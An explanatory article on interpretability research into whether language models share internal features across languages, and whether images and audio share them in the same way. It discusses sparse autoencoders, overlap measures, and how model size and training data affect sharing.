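# Features shared across languages, and whether images and audio are shared in the same way

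## What it means for a model to share features across languages, images and audio

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, usually in many languages, and it can then answer in French or Chinese as well as in English. Many newer models also accept photographs, speech and other sounds. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the steps that lead such a model from a question to an answer. These steps take the form of billions of numbers, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the numbers do.

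A model that can name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese might have separate machinery for each language, or shared machinery with a translation step at each end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of research on the company's Claude models, mostly supports shared machinery. It describes a space of concepts that several languages share, with the answer converted into the language of the question at the end. The same two possibilities exist for images and audio. A photograph of an elephant and the word "éléphant" might lead to one internal representation of elephants, or to two that training has linked.

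### From tokens to features

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The attention part of each layer moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it is the main place where they look for concepts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the expectation most researchers start from, that the middle layers hold the most abstract information. After the last layer, an output step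 converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, called a feature, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the residual stream points that way. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each neuron would then be a small part of many features.

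To pull the features apart, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the model's activity at one layer, a vector $x$, and learns to rebuild it as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total amount of feature activity:

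$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, drives most of the $f_i$ to zero, so each token uses only a few directions from a large dictionary. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which concepts to find. They collect the texts on which an entry is most active and name whatever those texts have in common, so the name is an interpretation. One entry in the 34-million-entry dictionary, for example, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary is also incomplete, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. The rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, so up to about a third of it may be missing from the dictionary. If a concept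 seems to have no shared feature, the model may still have one that the dictionary missed.

Suppose the dictionary contains an entry for large size that is active on "large" in an English sentence, "grand" in a French one and "大" in a Chinese one. Spelling cannot explain this, so the entry seems to track the meaning, which makes it a language-independent feature. A language-specific entry, which responds to any French text and stays at zero for the other two sentences, may also be active on "grand". The vector for "grand" contains both directions, along with a few hundred others, so a model can share meanings across languages and still represent which language it is processing.

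A list of active features doesn't show what the model does with them. To study this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP layers with features in place of neurons. It had 30 million features spread over all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Because every layer has features, researchers can compute which ones influenced each other and the final word for a given prompt. They draw these influences as an attribution graph. A connected group of features that together carry out some computation, such as the step from "small" to "large", is called a circuit. The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers check it with an intervention, in which they change a feature inside the real model and see whether the output changes as the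 graph predicts.

### How images and audio reach the model

Images have no words to split into tokens, so most models first pass them through an encoder, a separate network already trained on images or recordings. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses a typical set-up, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, each 14 pixels square. The encoder turns these patches into 256 vectors, and an adapter (here a single linear map) converts each vector to the width that the language model uses. The model then handles the vectors much as it would 256 tokens of text. Audio is usually processed the same way, often with an encoder built for speech recognition.

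Some recent designs do without the encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Gemma-4 12B, which cuts images into patches 48 pixels wide and sound into windows of 40 milliseconds, then maps each piece directly to a vector of 3,840 numbers in its residual stream. One second of speech becomes 25 vectors. Chameleon and Emu3, discussed in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), convert an image into codes from a fixed list, so that pieces of images and pieces of words appear in the same sequence. Models also differ in when they start training on images. Many developers add images to a language model that has already finished training on text, but Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 had images in their training data from the start, according to *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual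 Signals?* (2026).

These choices affect what a shared feature is evidence of. CLIP, a common image encoder, learned by matching pictures with their captions, so part of the work of connecting images to words happens before the language model receives any input. According to *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), the core assumption of the encoder-and-adapter design is that the vectors reaching the language model already carry high-level meaning. French and English sentences enter through the same token table without this preparation, so the model itself has to connect them. A feature shared by text and images is therefore better evidence about the language model when the images don't first pass through a caption-trained encoder.

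### Four claims

The account of shared features from research on languages consists of four claims, all of which Lindsey and colleagues make about English, French and Chinese.

1. The same features serve the same meaning, whichever language expresses it.
2. Sharing is greatest in the middle layers. The early layers turn a particular language into concepts, and the late layers turn concepts back into a particular language.
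3. The shared fraction grows with the size of the model.
4. Features taken from one language work when researchers put them into another.

Lindsey and colleagues measure the fraction of features shared between a passage and its translation. They list the features active anywhere in each text, then divide the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If an English paragraph activates 100 features, its French version also activates 100, and 60 are common to both, the fraction is 60 out of 140, or about 43%. Unrelated paragraphs also share some features, such as those for punctuation or for prose in general, so the figure is meaningful only when compared with a baseline from unrelated text.

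The claim about middle layers is intuitive, since a model must get from letters to meaning and back to letters. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives a more formal argument. It treats a sentence as the product of a hierarchy of rules, where languages share the upper rules and differ in the lower ones, and derives that similarity between languages should peak near the centre of a network. It also assumes that images have a similar hidden hierarchy. The semantic hub hypothesis goes further and proposes that a single space of meaning in the middle layers serves every type of input.

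The growth of sharing with model size is the least obvious of the four, since a small model has less room and so more to gain from storing each concept once. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks should nevertheless settle on similar representations, because more data and more tasks leave fewer solutions that fit everything, and larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple ones. Their hypothesis is mainly about separate networks coming to resemble each other, such as one trained on images and one trained on text. Applying it to features inside one network takes an extra step, though a natural one.

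Another claim is that features can be moved from one language to another and still work. Two passages can activate the same feature even if the rest of the model uses it in only one of them. To test whether the model uses the feature in both, researchers record the features for "hot" on an English prompt, insert them into a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", and see whether the answer becomes the French for "cold". A model could have overlapping features and still fail this test, so the two kinds of evidence need separate treatment.

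If images share features with text in the way that French shares them with English, a picture of an elephant beside a mouse should activate the large-size feature. The features active for a picture and its caption should overlap most in the middle layers, and the overlap should be higher in bigger models. Inserting size features recorded from a sentence should change a model's answer about a picture. Similar predictions apply to audio. But there are two reasons to doubt that the parallel will be exact.

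### No exact translation

A paragraph of English has a near-exact equivalent in French. Translation always loses something, such as a pun or the choice between "tu" and "vous", but the two versions say almost the same thing, so a researcher who finds little overlap between their features can reasonably conclude that the model represents them differently. An image has no such equivalent in words. Huh and colleagues raise this as a problem for their own hypothesis that representations converge. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, they note, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument for convergence holds strictly only when each form of input preserves all the information in the underlying event. Otherwise, they suggest, the information the two forms share limits how similar their representations can become.

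Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an image can have many valid captions and a caption can fit many images, so a vision model and a language model can sensibly disagree about which examples are most similar. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption may pick a car of the same make in any pose.

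The mismatch also distorts the counting. Suppose a caption activates 100 features and the photograph activates 400, because the photograph also shows a fence, some wet grass and the late afternoon light. Even if all the caption's features are active on the photograph, the shared fraction is only 100 out of 400, or 25%. That score would suggest poor sharing in a translation pair, but here it mostly reflects how much the caption left out. Researchers can write longer captions, or count only how many of the caption's features are active on the photograph. Each method gives a different number, so later comparisons have to account for which one was used.

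Whether audio counts as a separate modality from text can depend on the recording and the task. *What is Multimodality?* (2021) proposes that two forms of language are separate modalities when converting one into the other loses information the task needs, such as intonation or hesitation in speech. By that definition, English and French text come close to being a single modality. Recorded speech and its transcript may count as one modality if a task needs only the words, but as two if it depends on the speaker's mood. The sound of rain on a roof or of a cello has no transcript and can only be described, like a photograph.

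### No matching output stage

A model that accepts French also writes French, so it converts French words to concepts and concepts back to French words. The claim that sharing peaks in the middle of the model depends on both conversions. Many models that accept images or audio never produce them. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort 43 models by what they take in and what they produce. Sixteen, including Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4, take in images or other media and write only text. Fifteen others can generate the kinds of input they accept, including images for Chameleon and Emu3.5 and speech for Moshi.

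A model that outputs only text isn't trained to turn concepts back into pixels or sound in its late layers. Overlap between a picture and its caption might therefore keep rising to the last layer, level off, or follow a pattern not seen between languages, so the lack of a fall at the end would not by itself refute the idea of shared middle layers. When a model has a separate encoder, much of the conversion from pixels to concepts also happens outside the language model, so the early layers that researchers examine may do little of it. In encoder-free models, those layers would have to do the conversion themselves, and Harwath and colleagues set out to test whether they do.

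Interventions are also more limited with images than with languages when a model writes only text. Researchers can change the language of the reply, for example from French to Chinese, while keeping the question the same, but they cannot switch the reply to an image. They can still insert features from text while the model processes an image, or the reverse, but they have to observe the effect in the model's text output.

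## Counting the features that languages share, and how the count changes with model size

Tracing one prompt in three languages can show that the same features are active in each, but a few hand-picked prompts are weak evidence about ordinary text. After tracing their examples, Lindsey and colleagues therefore counted shared features over whole paragraphs. They reasoned that if the same features are active on a text and its translation, but not on two unrelated texts, the model must represent the content in a form that both languages use. The claim that larger models share more features across languages is based on this count.

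### Comparing a paragraph with its translation

The researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate each one into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they then computed the shared fraction separately at every layer, from the lists of cross-layer transcoder features active anywhere in each version:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

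Here $A$ and $B$ are the two lists. This measure is usually called intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists).

Suppose that at one middle layer the English version of a paragraph activates 400 features, the French version activates 350, and 250 features appear on both lists. The lists contain 400 + 350 − 250 = 500 different features, so the overlap is 250 / 500 = 0.5. This figure can make the sharing look smaller than it is, because 63% of the English features and 71% of the French ones also appear in the other language. Because the lists differ in length, the overlap could not exceed 350 / 400 = 0.875, even if every French feature were also on the English list.

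Treating a paragraph as an unordered list of features makes it possible to compare translations that can't be matched token by token. French usually puts the adjective after the noun, Chinese is written without spaces, and the three versions break into different numbers of tokens. But the list ignores how strongly or how often each feature is active, so a feature that is weakly active on one comma counts as much as one that is strongly active in every sentence.

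For the baseline, Lindsey and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. In the invented example, suppose an English paragraph and an unrelated French one also activate 400 and 350 features but share only 100. The overlap is then 100 / 650, or about 0.15. If the layer had a million features and each paragraph activated a random selection, the expected number shared would be 400 × 350 / 1,000,000, or less than one. The 100 shared features would be those that almost any prose activates. Only the gap between this 0.15 and the translations' 0.5 reflects the meaning the translations share.

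Language-specific features keep the overlap below 1 even in a model that shares every concept. Machine translation may raise the overlap a little, since it can stay closer to the English wording than a French writer would. Both effects matter more for the absolute overlap than for a comparison of two models on the same paragraphs.

### Layers and scripts

The claim that sharing peaks in the middle layers comes from this count. Lindsey and colleagues link the low overlap in the first and last layers to earlier research suggesting that a model's early layers reassemble words from fragments and its late layers turn the output word back into fragments. Languages differ in their fragments and spellings, so the features that handle them are unlikely to recur in a translation.

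Claude 3.5 Haiku had more feature overlap between languages than the smaller model it was compared with, and the increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. These pairs are more informative than English with French, which share an alphabet and thousands of identical or nearly identical spellings ("animal", "nation", "important"), so a feature that tracks a string of letters can be active on both versions of a text regardless of meaning. English and Chinese texts have few tokens in common beyond digits and the occasional name in Latin letters, so their overlap has to come mostly from features that track something other than spelling. A larger model that links more meanings across languages would gain most on such pairs.

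However, the smaller model may just have been worse at Chinese. A model that understands little of a Chinese paragraph will represent it mainly as characters and fragments, so it will have few concepts to match those in the English version. The gain in overlap would then come from better Chinese, rather than from larger networks tending to merge what they already represent in each language. Overlap scores alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

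### Two models, two dictionaries

Anthropic reports that shared circuitry increases with model scale, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The evidence for this trend comes from only two models. The smaller one is almost certainly an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues don't name it, but their acknowledgements list only that model and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the targets of the research, and the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, also uses an 18-layer language model.

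A commercial product and a research model differ in more than size. The two may have been trained on different amounts of text, with different shares of French and Chinese, and Anthropic's accounts of the comparison don't give these figures. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful on this point than the company's summary. They describe the research model as "smaller, less capable" and suggest a link between shared representations and capability.

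The phrase "more than twice" is also ambiguous, because the company doesn't specify the layers, the language pair, or whether it calculated the ratio before or after subtracting the baseline. As a made-up example, if the smaller model scored 0.2, Haiku scored 0.3, and unrelated paragraphs scored 0.1 in both, Haiku's overlap would be one and a half times as high before subtracting the baseline and twice as high after.

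Each model needs its own transcoder, and two transcoders can divide the same concepts differently. Researchers have found that a transcoder's dictionary may contain several narrow entries where one broad entry would do, which they call feature splitting. In the invented example with 250 common features, suppose 50 of them split into an English version and a French version. The lists still have 400 and 350 entries, but now only 200 match, so the overlap falls from 0.5 to 200 / 550, or 0.36, even though the model hasn't changed. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore treat the generalisation they can detect as a lower bound.

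A lower bound is enough to show that sharing exists, but it is less helpful for a ratio of two models' scores, because the scores may fall short by different amounts. A dictionary can also make the score too high. For example, if it has few entries for patterns specific to Chinese, the Chinese lists will be short and consist mostly of shared features.

### How far the dictionary can move the number

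*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect, because the researchers trained two dictionaries for the same layers of five small open models, which had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model worked through 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six languages, fed its written solutions back through it, and recorded the residual stream.

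Both dictionaries are sparse autoencoders that allow exactly 128 features to be active on a token. The ordinary one learned only to rebuild the model's activity. The other, which Bogdanov and Huang call a geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder, also learned to give similar features to text about the same problem. For each token $i$, its training adds a penalty of this form:

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

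The number $s_{ij}$ is high when tokens $i$ and $j$ have similar active features. The set $P_i$ contains the other tokens from solutions to the same problem, in any language and at any position. The penalty shrinks as a token's features resemble those of tokens from the same problem more than those from other problems. This is a contrastive loss, so "contrastive dictionary" is a useful short name.

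Their shared fraction is the number of features active in both languages divided by 128, the number of active features listed for each token. They compare single tokens, matched by counting back from the end of each solution. A shared fraction of $\varphi$ equals an intersection over union of $\varphi / (2 - \varphi)$, so 50% corresponds to about 0.33. The ranges below cover the layers they examined in each model.

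| Model | Parameters | Problems kept | Shared fraction, ordinary dictionary | Shared fraction, contrastive dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 151 | 11–62% | 16–67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 202 | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 60 | 4–6% | 1–17% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 63 | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 137 | 87–96% | 85–94% |

At layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction is 18% with the ordinary dictionary and 45% with the contrastive one, although the model, the text and the number of entries are the same. This 2.5-fold difference is bigger than the one Anthropic reports between its two models. The contrastive dictionary is an extreme case, since its training favoured sharing, and it usually rebuilds the model's activity less accurately. Two ordinary dictionaries should differ by less. But because changing the dictionary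 can more than double the shared fraction, the comparison of Haiku with the smaller model needs either a check that the dictionaries are equally good or several dictionaries for each model.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the additional shared features work the same way in both languages. They took the features active in both languages, replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed per swapped feature. If a feature works the same way in both languages, the swap should change the probabilities little. The contrastive dictionary reduced the change in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 7 of 17 Llama layers, 7 of 20 Phi layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. So a higher overlap score was a poor guide to whether the features were interchangeable.

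Most of the features Gemma shares don't depend on the content, which keeps its result from being the strongest evidence of sharing in the table. Gemma's ordinary dictionary shares about 90% of its active features even between different problems, which is the kind of overlap an unrelated-paragraph baseline is meant to detect. The figure is also in doubt because the dictionaries learned from rescaled activity, but the main swapping runs fed them activity on its original scale. When Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swaps with rescaled activity, the absolute numbers of shared features changed in the other models, and the Gemma layer they tried produced no valid result.

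They then looked up the features that recur most consistently across languages, at one layer in each of four models. Some were active on the full stop after a final answer, and one on the verb that introduces the answer ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish). Others were active where a new step of reasoning starts. These features track the layout of a worked solution, which the languages have in common, more than the mathematics. Translations of varied paragraphs, as in Anthropic's measurement, are a better test of shared meaning.

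The choice of text may also explain why studies disagree about the late layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that overlap falls near the end of the network, but in Qwen3-1.7B the shared fraction rises from 11% at layer 16 to 62% at layer 26, close to the end. Bogdanov and Huang measured at most the last 500 tokens of each solution, where much of the text is digits, symbols and punctuation. If the next token is nearly the same in all six languages, the late layers would need few language-specific features. This is a guess, which could be tested by running the same dictionaries on ordinary prose.

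### Newer models share more

One way to avoid the trouble with dictionaries is to count the model's own neurons instead. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. But a single neuron usually serves several unrelated functions, so a neuron that two languages share needn't correspond to a shared concept.

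Chen and colleagues use "neuron" loosely, for any single row or column of the model's parameter matrices, including those in the attention layers. They count neuron $n$ as related to a language if removing it changes the output by at least a threshold $\sigma$ on every sentence $x$ in that language:

$$\lVert M(x) - M_{-n}(x) \rVert_2 \ge \sigma$$

$M(x)$ is the model's output and $M_{-n}(x)$ is its output with the neuron set to zero. Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so the effect is estimated on the neuron's own layer. The model was run on 1,000 sentences of web text in each of six languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. A neuron is shared if it is related to all six. The ratio is the number of shared neurons divided by the average number of "exclusive" neurons per language.

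The related neurons are often under 1% of the total, with shared and exclusive neurons each making up very roughly 0.3%. Chen and colleagues found that among models of similar size from the same series, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with every generation. It also rose with the models' scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.92 within the groups. But the groups are small, and a correlation across three models can easily be high by chance. Across families, the Gemma models had both the best multilingual scores and the highest ratios.

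The paper's formula counts a neuron as exclusive to French if it is related to French but not to every one of the six languages. A neuron related to every language except Swahili therefore counts as exclusive to each of the other five, which makes the ratio very sensitive to the model's weakest language.

Suppose each of six languages has 100 related neurons, 40 of which are common to all six. The ratio of shared neurons to the average number of exclusive ones is 40 / 60, or 0.67. Now suppose that 20 of the remaining neurons serve every language except Swahili, and that a new generation of the model starts to use them for Swahili too. The shared set grows to 60, the average exclusive set shrinks to about 43, and the ratio roughly doubles to 1.4, although sharing between English and French has not changed. Better training in Thai and Swahili could account for part of the rise that Chen and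 colleagues report.

They also measured how much the shared neurons matter by removing each group of neurons and dividing the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by the number of neurons in the group. In the older models, Qwen1.5 and the first Llama, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons did far more damage in every language, often by several orders of magnitude. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. This result is more convincing than the ratio because the difference is very large and doesn't depend on the model's weakest language in the same way.

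A follow-up training experiment gave less clear results. Chen and colleagues continued training three Llama models on ordinary multilingual text while updating only one group of neurons. They expected a model whose shared neurons are already important to benefit most from training its exclusive ones. Llama-3.1-8B, whose shared neurons were the most important, fit this expectation, gaining 4.0 points on school mathematics from training its exclusive neurons. But Llama-3.2-1B, whose shared neurons were the least important, also gained more from training its exclusive neurons (4.2 points) than its shared ones (3.1). The test has 250 problems per language, so four points is ten problems.

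Chen and colleagues establish that sharing, as they measure it, rises between generations of models with about the same number of parameters. Size can't explain this rise, so the cause must be something in the training, such as more text, a different mixture of languages or a better method. If newer and better-trained models share more at a fixed size, the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and the research model could exist without any contribution from size.

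### Closer languages share more

A single ratio for six languages also doesn't show which languages share features with each other. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the Qwen developers' report on a set of public sparse autoencoders, examines this for insults and other toxic language. The team used texts in 13 languages, including English, Russian, French, Hindi, Tatar and Amharic, with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless examples in each for finding features. For every feature, they computed the share of toxic texts on which it was active anywhere, minus the share of harmless ones. They kept the ten features with the largest difference in each language at each layer, and measured the overlap between the lists for each pair of languages, again by intersection over union.

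Closely related languages, especially the European ones, shared the most features, and distant pairs shared far fewer. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, as in Anthropic's paragraphs, even though the Qwen Team used a different model family, a different kind of dictionary and a single subject. The middle-layer pattern therefore seems fairly robust, except in the mathematics solutions.

The team also tested whether features found in English can detect toxic text in other languages. Their detector, which gets no further training, flags a text as toxic if any of a few chosen features is active on any token. In English it scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. The English features also did well on Russian and French, worse on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic.

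Toxic language is a hard case for sharing because insults depend on local slang and taboo. The examples in different languages may also contain different kinds of abuse, so some of the effect of distance may come from the texts. Comparing lists of ten features is also a coarse measure, since two languages with five features in common score 5 / 15, or 0.33, and a sixth raises the score to 0.43. But the English detector's performance doesn't depend on matching lists, and it also falls with distance. In practice, a language-independent feature may work well for a group of related languages and only partly for others. Lindsey and colleagues' three languages include only one distant case.

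### Models of different sizes from one generation

The cleanest available test of size compares models that one developer trained at about the same time, with similar methods and text. The Qwen Team ran their toxicity analysis on two such models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The larger model had somewhat higher and more stable overlap between languages, and its English features transferred better to the other languages. This supports the claim about size, but the dictionary for the 8B model has about 64,000 entries, compared with 32,000 for the 1.7B model, so its ten best features come from a larger pool.

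Bogdanov and Huang compare two Qwen models of the same generation, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and do not find that the larger one shares more features across languages. The shared fraction rises with depth along nearly the same curve in both, and at the deepest layers examined it is higher in the smaller model, at 62% against 51%. The fraction varies much more between model families than between these two sizes. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B are close in size, but their shared fractions are around 90% and 5%. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale, although "architecture" here includes everything that differs between developers, such as the training text. The increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is also modest, and an effect of size may appear only with a larger increase.

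Chen and colleagues' collection is the only one of these that covers more than two sizes within a generation. It has four Qwen1.5 models and four Qwen2.5 models, each set running from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. However, they group their findings by release date and multilingual ability, and draw no conclusion about size within a generation. Their closest evidence on size comes from the models chosen for the training experiment, where Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B represent low, medium and high importance of shared neurons. Importance rises with size across those three models, but this does not show whether the larger models have proportionally more shared neurons. The comparison also mixes two releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

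Someone could now repeat Anthropic's paragraph measurement on more than two model sizes without training new dictionaries. The Qwen Team has published sparse autoencoders for every layer of Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with 16 entries per dimension of the residual stream and the same limits on how many can be active. The comparison would be imperfect because the 27B dictionaries come from an instruction-trained model and the others come from base models. The release includes two sparsity settings, so repeating the measurement with both would show how much of any trend depends on the dictionary.

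Even a smooth rise in shared features over three model sizes would not show what in the training causes it. The neuron counts suggest that the training text matters at least as much as size. The way to test this is to train otherwise similar models on different mixtures of languages, as Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*.

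## Training experiments on what makes languages share features

Harrasse and colleagues trained nine small models. Four have 12 layers, in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained these on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They trained a fifth 12-layer model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. They trained four smaller models, with 4 layers, on simple stories translated into all five languages, in the same four mixtures.

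Each 12-layer model has about 178 million parameters and, under the researchers' rule of 20 tokens per parameter, trains on 3.55 billion tokens. Arabic gets about 89 million of these in the 90% mixture, compared with 710 million in the balanced one. All the models use the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of the five languages, so changing the mixture doesn't change how text splits into tokens. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, with about 25,000 features per layer, on activity drawn equally from every language.

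### The entropy score

Harrasse and colleagues don't compare a text with its translation. They ask how evenly each feature's activity is spread over the languages. They cut the text into sequences of 16 tokens, each in a single language, and count the sequences $A_l(f)$ in language $l$ on which feature $f$ is active at least once. The share belonging to each language, and the score, are then:

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

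The sum is the entropy of the five shares, and dividing by $\log 5$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature active only on French text scores 0. A feature active on equal numbers of French and German sequences, and on nothing else, has two shares of 1/2 and scores $\log 2 / \log 5$, or 0.43. A feature split equally among four languages scores 0.86, and one split equally among all five scores 1.

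Middling scores are harder to interpret. If 80% of a feature's sequences are English and each other language has 5%, the feature scores 0.48. That is higher than the French and German feature's score, although most people would call this an English feature after looking at its examples. A high score doesn't guarantee shared meaning either. A feature for commas would score close to 1, and the method has no baseline from unrelated text to filter out such features.

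For each layer, the researchers average the scores, giving more weight to features that are active more often. They mostly use scores computed from only the 100 sequences on which a feature is most active. Many features in the first layer respond to one token and are also weakly active on unrelated tokens in other languages, which makes them look more multilingual than they are. Scores computed over a large general sample of text are higher, but they vary across the layers in much the same way.

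### Sharing by layer and by mixture

In all four 12-layer models, the score is low in the early layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again towards the output. The model without English has the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. This is the most useful result of the experiment because it is evidence against the idea that languages share features in the middle layers only because the model converts everything into its dominant language. In Llama-3.2-1B, an existing Meta model with about a billion parameters, the score also rises and then falls, apart from a jump in the last layer that the researchers attribute to weakly active features in the transcoder.

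The 4-layer models don't show the pattern; their layers all have similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. That may be right, since four layers leave little room between an input stage and an output stage. But the training text could be responsible, because the 4-layer models were trained on children's stories and the 12-layer models on web pages.

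Particular concepts can go missing even when the average over thousands of features stays the same. The researchers traced prompts such as "The opposite of 'men' is" and grouped related features by hand into clusters. In the 90% English model, the Arabic version of this prompt did not activate a cluster for men and women that was mostly present for the other languages, and the model got the answer wrong. The cluster appeared for Arabic once English was down to 50% of the text. When the researchers added the cluster's features to the Arabic run, the model answered correctly. They tried a range of strengths to find one that worked, so this shows that the features can produce the Arabic word, but not how much the model would use them without this intervention.

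Sharing also depends on the kind of word. For prompts that end in a content word, such as the one that begins "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers had clusters common to all five languages. For "It was a piece", where the next word is "of", the features were mostly specific to one language. This is consistent with shared features tracking concepts, since a preposition has little meaning outside its own language's grammar.

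Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rises from 77% when English is 20% of the training text to 84% when it is 90%. Pairs of non-English languages overlap more in the balanced model, by 89% on average, but this gap nearly closes in the model trained on 90% English text. The researchers conclude that English acts as a point of convergence and that training data is partly responsible for the sharing.

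The direction of the trend is plausible, but these percentages are hard to trust. They count language-specific features, which the paper defines as active on at least 3% of tokens, with at least half of their active sequences in the language concerned. Every sequence is in only one language, so a feature could qualify as both French and English only if exactly half its active sequences were French and the other half English. The overlaps should therefore be close to zero, and some other calculation must have produced them. In the 90% model, Chinese and Arabic also overlap more (86.6%) than French and German (78.1%), whereas the Qwen Team found that related languages share more.

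### The features that set the output language

If the middle layers serve all the languages, later layers have to put the answer in the right one. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in the last layers that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. The tokens where these features are inactive are mostly at the start of a sequence, where it is often unclear whether the text will be French, English or German. The attribution graphs connect these features directly to the token table and to features in the early layers, so the model seems to represent the language alongside the meaning from the beginning.

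To check that the features control the output, the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, using the values recorded on a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words. Making it the top-ranked word usually required changing more features or searching over feature strengths. In both the GPT-2 models and Llama, the dominant language, English, has fewer of these frequent features than the others, which suggests that English is the default output and the model needs fewer features to select it.

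The same late layers changed most when the researchers gave a trained model extra training in Arabic, German or Chinese. A model's weakness in a language therefore seems to come partly from a poor connection between shared concepts and that language's words. Arabic also has a problem at the input. Even with the balanced tokenizer, Arabic words average 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53. Most of the Arabic fragments mean nothing by themselves, so the first few layers have to reassemble them into words before doing anything else.

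### Is the architecture responsible?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude from the model trained without English that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property". The experiment supports the narrower claim that sharing doesn't require a dominant language, English or otherwise. Showing that the architecture causes sharing would require changing the architecture while keeping the training text the same. The pattern disappeared when they cut the model from 12 layers to 4, their only architectural change, but they also changed the text.

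The models are also small, with 178 million parameters. About 92 million of these are in a table that stores 768 numbers for each of 119,547 tokens, so only around 85 million are in the processing layers. The researchers say their findings may not hold for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

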